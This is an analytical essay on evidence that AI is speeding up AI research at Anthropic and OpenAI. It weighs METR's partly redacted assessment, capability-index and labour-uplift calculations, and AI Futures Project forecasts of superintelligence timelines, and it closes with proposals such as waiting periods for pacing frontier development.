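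METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

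Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The company's reason is serious, since publishing a faster way to build AI could speed up the whole industry. But the same reason could justify hiding almost any good evidence about why research had become faster, and outsiders need that evidence to judge METR's conclusion.

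METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A second independent group could also review the evidence confidentially, to keep it from competitors.

Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

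### The capability index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI introduced the original index in October 2025 because models were reaching the top scores on individual benchmarks, so a single test could no longer compare the best ones.

The index gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. The expected result of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

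*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply results on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. Researchers can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models that were tested on both.

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one with 160 would score 73%, one with 170 would score 88%, and one with 180 would score 95%. Each 10-point gain in capability adds less to the score as it approaches 100%, so a few extra correct answers can raise the index a lot. METR warned that the benchmarks Anthropic uses were increasingly saturated in this way.

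The formula also assumes something about how hard the remaining questions are. Answering the last 5% of a benchmark is a large advance if those questions are much harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. The results don't directly show how much harder they are, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on how far apart the index places different scores.

### Twice the old pace, give or take

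METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A pace of 1.9 means the latest year brought almost two years of progress at the old rate. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or assumptions about difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so their range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrower interval.

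METR gave two possible explanations for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look bigger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including competitors' models could hide some of the real acceleration. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from the spring, followed by progress at the old pace. METR also included newer unreleased models, dated from when most employees could use them, and these made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. According to Mowshowitz, adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier reports, to about 1.9.

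The earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. The choice of starting period matters because the field's pace had already changed once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering.

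Most, but not all, of the METR team accepted the overall judgement of about 2. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks. A company could double its progress on those without getting much better at choosing research questions, whose answers nobody has written down in advance.

### How much was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, its guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

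If research is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is still a large effect but less than a doubling.

The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Both could be true, since a company can hire more people and also give them better tools, but these accounts are a good reason not to treat 80% as a measurement.

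AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. So if METR is right about AI's share, AI can start speeding up its own development before a company has a fully automated researcher.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details. The finding is evidence against a very tight limit on experiments, but it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic could keep getting more.

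### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

1. **Software has to speed up by more than the overall pace.** Suppose better software and more training compute each used to triple effective compute every year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, software has to improve 27-fold, which is three triplings in a year instead of one. Cotra estimates that software progress has to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the speed-up and AI's share in it. This step assumes that training compute kept growing at the old rate, and that a doubled pace on the index means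 a doubled growth rate of effective compute.

2. **Labour has to speed up by more than software.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. This assumes that the supply of experiment compute grew no faster than before.

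3. **The uplift has to keep growing.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In the past, hiring and growth in compute made up for this, but the number of human researchers is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply the rest. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra puts the necessary labour uplift at about 10. This assumes that ideas get harder to find as software improves, and that AI has been driving the faster pace for long enough to matter.

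The third step can greatly change the answer. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, the returns to research (*r*) are 1.2, and software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. This pace would require an uplift of about 6 at the start, about 12 after three months, and about 25 after six months. The result therefore depends on when AI became the main cause of the speed-up, which METR could describe only roughly.

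The first two steps are just as sensitive to their starting numbers. The table assumes that software and training compute contributed equally to past progress, and it leaves out the third step.

| Overall pace caused by AI | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift if experiment compute grew as before | Labour uplift if extra experiment compute matched extra labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
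| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The last column shows an objection from Tadepalli's (2026) *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, and concludes that allowing for this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is different from research compute.

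Tadepalli's argument rests partly on what Anthropic had reason to do, and the public can't check how much compute for experiments the company added. Anthropic's spending on computing rose, but it was already growing quickly before October 2025, and only growth beyond that trend would explain an acceleration.

A software intelligence explosion has to work without more chips, so any part of the speed-up that needed them wouldn't carry over to it. This is true even though AI deserves some credit for the extra compute at Anthropic, since the company bought it to make use of AI's help.

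Cotra's second step could also be wrong in the other direction, by understating the labour needed. If experiment compute has a weight of two thirds, making software progress three times as fast takes 27 times as much labour rather than 9. If compute and labour are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour alone could at most double the pace. So if METR is right about both the pace and AI's share, either experiments limit research less than the strongest version of the compute objection implies, or Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before.

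### What the staff reported

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that the average is surprisingly close to an uplift of 10.

The match isn't strong support for Cotra's estimate. With slightly different assumptions, the same reasoning gives anything from 2 to more than 25, so a poll average would have a good chance of falling in that range. People may also have thought mainly of the tasks where AI helps most. A researcher who writes code 30 times as fast but spends as much time in meetings as before has a labour uplift much smaller than 30.

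Other evidence from earlier in the year suggested smaller gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called the eightfold rise in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) took 2.5 as a central estimate of the labour uplift from coding agents, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half of progress, the overall pace would rise only about 1.3-fold, the low end of what METR considered plausible.

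Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, thought a labour uplift that large was very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Those estimates came before the internal models of October, so they don't refute a tenfold uplift. But Kwa's and Cotra's central estimates can both be right only if the uplift quadrupled within a few months or AI helps a great deal with work other than coding. A better test would repeat METR's comparison of people working with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, but with Anthropic's own researchers, its newest model and more than one task.

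### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

The pace of progress also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. Cotra describes the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, in the version that took effect in July 2026, as having two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
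- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under 2x and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x.

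METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful with uncertainty this large, but it can matter a great deal under a policy with a threshold at 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also called it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February report, writing in its May review (METR, 2026) that it would probably have disagreed with that report's conclusion if it had had only the evidence Anthropic presented.

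In early November, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The policy's wording favours Cotra, because an *expected* doubling is enough and AI only has to be a *plausible* cause. The best argument on the other side is that the policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR used an average over 19 months that may have included a slow stretch. A pace 1.9 times that average could be well under twice the fastest earlier rate. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

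A threshold that depends on such choices is hard for anyone outside the company to apply. Before it measures the next model, Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the baseline rate, the index it uses and the value that would count as a doubling.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Evidence from a second company uses a different measure, pretraining loss. This is how badly a model, after the main stage of its training, predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss on a token is 1.39 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if it gave it a probability of one half.

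OpenAI published its record of these losses in November 2026. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. With steady growth in compute, the loss would normally fall more and more slowly, because each doubling of compute tends to reduce it by less than the one before.

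The factor of seven isn't comparable with the 1.9 for Anthropic because loss and the capability index use different scales, and a given fall in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability. Pretraining loss also leaves out improvements from later training, such as practice on scored tasks. But it doesn't depend on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, so the sudden change at OpenAI makes it less likely that the acceleration at Anthropic is only a product of the index used to measure it.

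The loss record doesn't show how much AI contributed. A much larger training run, better data or a better network design could each make the loss fall faster, and AI might have helped a lot or a little with any of them. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to publish the compute used for each model and test the main changes in method one at a time. It would also need records of which changes its AI systems proposed or carried out.

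## Forecasts of the path from automated research to superintelligence

Forecasting superintelligence means estimating when AI will be able to do research, how much faster research will then go, and how long the speed-up will last. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published such forecasts since April 2025, along with its definitions, model and revisions, so outsiders can check its record.

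### Four milestones

| Milestone | What the AI has to be |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
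| Superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions depend on what a company would choose, which is hard to observe because no company will fire its engineers as a test. But they avoid disputes about test scores. An AI that fails at a few kinds of programming could still be an Automated Coder if losing it would hurt the company more than losing its engineers.

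TED-AI is close to the strictest version of the remote-worker definition. People often call it "superintelligence", but the AI Futures Project places it one milestone before superintelligence, which is the last. That last milestone is much easier to reach than superintelligence as Chalmers defines it.

### From coding to research judgement

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes the group's current model, which simulates a loop:

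1. Better coding lets a company turn ideas into working experiments faster.
2. Experiment compute limits how many of those experiments it can run.
3. Better "research taste", or judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments, lets it learn more from each one.
4. The resulting software progress, together with more training compute, produces an AI that is better at both coding and judgement.

Once AI does all the coding, further gains in coding matter less and less, because experiments have to wait for chips. Progress from there to superintelligence depends mostly on judgement. By the forecasters' median estimates in August 2026, going from the median researcher's judgement to the best human researcher's has about the same effect as running four times as many experiments.

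In the fastest simulations, better judgement alone makes each doubling of AI's abilities quicker than the last. This requires judgement to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find, much as Forethought's loop requires *r* to be above 1. In other simulations, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more chips. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three years.

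The model originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. The forecasters had to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and whether each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. They expected the doublings to speed up, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

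Suppose the time horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes four months, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year. That is 11 doublings away. If every doubling takes four months, the Automated Coder arrives in 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in 27 months, and if each takes 10% more, it arrives in 74. METR warned in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the parameter controlling this change in doubling time could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model doesn't use time horizons, but it also doesn't separate coding from judgement.

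### The dates moved later, then earlier

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because they thought a long delay was more plausible than a very early arrival. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

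By December 2025, the group's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its old one. The forecasters had changed the estimate mostly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. They wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence about AI.

The dates then moved earlier again.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
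|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change, explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), came mainly from METR's newer measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, which follows fairly directly from the data. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. That cut was a judgement about how hard the milestone is, and he made it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

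In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assumed that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially.

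Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, and the extra speed doubled every 3.5 months, the date moves to the middle of 2027.

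Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the uncertain inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their views. Forecasts by different people using the same model were further apart. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave the same chance that it would arrive after April 2030.

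The group also compares events with the original scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date. The objection was serious because uplift drives the loop.

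### The November forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic made that gap look much smaller. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. This speedup came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before the update, the group had judged overall progress to be somewhat behind the scenario.

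The group used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Assume research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much uplift each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
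| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The two dates for research judgement differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. For the capabilities index, the date is December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate, and July if all of the speed-up from AI happened in the past 12 months. The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. But staff may exaggerate their uplift, which would make the second date too early.

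All the update's authors thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most rely on information about Anthropic, either from the company itself or through METR's assessment. If Anthropic's progress was unusually fast for reasons that won't last, most of the dates are too early.

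### What the under-4% figure says about the model

Three months earlier, fewer than 4% of the model's simulations had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produce the fastest progress. To make the new forecast, the group kept the model and its range of inputs but discarded the simulations that didn't match that speed-up.

This is a standard way to learn from evidence, and it works well when the model's structure is right and only the inputs are uncertain. If the structure is wrong, the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The chance of a speed-up this large was 4% under the model. If someone was 80% confident in the model in August and thought the chance was 30% if the model was wrong, seeing the speed-up should lower their confidence to about 35% (0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3)). They should then be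 reluctant to rely on the model for the harder question of what happens after a SAR.

The group treated the miss as a real failure. It looked for explanations, including possible problems with the inputs and the model itself, but reached no strong conclusions. In December 2025, it had moved its dates later largely because it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. METR later found that speedup to be surprisingly high, so the change may have made the model worse.

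METR's figure could also be wrong. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the overall pace had risen only 1.3-fold, which would make the model's August forecast look much better. The filtered result is fragile too. When the group also required simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the SAR date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that reach 1.7.

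So the February date deserves little weight. The simpler methods better support a SAR in 2027 because they need fewer assumptions, but several of them assume that a short recent trend will continue. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought the shift towards earlier dates was justified, but worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than just possible.

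People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason not to dismiss early dates just because they sound extreme. They provide less evidence about the step from a SAR to superintelligence, since nobody has yet seen an AI take over research completely.

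### The case for a slower path

The best-known alternative is the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In their view, after a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products with it, and other organisations have to change how they work, which depends on people, laws and habits. They also argue that AI has to learn some skills in real settings where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars, for instance, needed years of testing on roads after the first impressive demonstrations.

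Experts on AI research are similarly divided. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers think the growing use of AI in research points towards full automation and perhaps a rapid acceleration. Others consider it a mundane extension of the software researchers already use.

Slow adoption is a strong argument against sudden changes across the economy, but a weaker one against a SAR. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, without waiting for customers or building a product. The argument about learning from the real world matters more later, when an AI that is excellent at AI research has to become excellent at everything else.

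*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) focuses on the step from automated research to TED-AI. METR found evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, but that evidence doesn't show that automated research will quickly lead to TED-AI. People who expect slow progress often argue that AI will need data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. The AI Futures Project described its own model's translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

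An AI researcher can often test a change to a small model within hours, but finding out how a drug affects people over five years generally takes five years, unless an earlier measurement reliably predicts the result. A thousand copies of an AI could design a thousand trials at once, but no trial would finish sooner. Still, TED-AI only has to match the best human experts, who learned under the same delays, and much of what they learned is already in writing. The delay is therefore a better argument against expecting superhuman medicine in 2027 than against expecting an AI that equals today's best doctors at diagnosis.

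Another possible obstacle is open-ended work, whose results software can't easily check. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Opus 5 matched expert humans in research judgement. These results are impressive, but the tasks were verifiable, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check for months.

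Tadepalli also doubts the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October, because even a sevenfold uplift would have remarkable implications. If research output rises with the square root of headcount, making everyone seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then be willing to fire 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. By a similar calculation, it should be willing to give up 91% of its experiment compute to keep them.

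OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to have the latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up only 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, which Tadepalli calculates implies an uplift of about 1.3. The total uplift from AI at OpenAI must be higher if GPT-5.2 was already useful. Asking about trades is still a good idea, because it's harder to answer casually about losing 40% of your colleagues than about feeling 12 times faster.

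He adds that Google DeepMind caught up on public benchmarks in late 2026, although many people thought its internal models were weaker than its rivals'. If AI's help with research had become decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. They may still be ahead in private, so this is only weak evidence that AI's help had not become decisive.

### A review of the forecasting methods

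*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews surveys, prediction markets and models for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

The review found that forecasts had moved earlier across several methods and definitions. In successive surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues think agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal, but it does so less because forecasters read the same news and each other's work.

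They were much less positive about the reliability of any particular date. The field has almost no forecasts of AGI whose outcomes are known, so nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Influential models also lack independent validation. Different definitions explain part of the disagreement, but people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

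Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures, and deciding in advance what evidence should change the plan. For example, they suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios if AI completes, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. This approach seems more useful than trying to decide between February and September 2027, given that the AI Futures Project's forecasts have missed in both directions.

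They also want forecasts to show how different decisions would change the outcome. The AI Futures Project's model can do this by running the same simulation with and without a policy.

### Slowing the loop deliberately

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

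On November 30 he made a more specific proposal. After developing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic would try a voluntary 14-day version, and it delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to estimate how a wait would affect SAR and TED-AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

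| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are fairly short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They grow at later milestones because an older model is further behind the newest when progress is fast. If software efficiency doubles every three months, software from 60 days ago is about 63% as efficient as the newest. If it doubles every month, the figure is about 25%. The rule therefore slows the loop most when it is running fastest, which is presumably why Amodei compared the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

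Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the postponement. The effect is small because researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks and can use those improvements when the training run begins. The estimate doesn't measure the value of any safety work done in that time.

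All of these estimates depend on the AI Futures model, so Gould and Bostock's results aren't an independent check on Lifland's. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60–90 day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The rule would achieve much less if a company could use many small upgrades immediately because none was "significantly" better than the last.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to close that loophole. A company would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The rule would apply to a whole family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

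Whether a few months would be enough depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. Since the United States isn't that many years ahead of China, he thinks this would probably require an international agreement.
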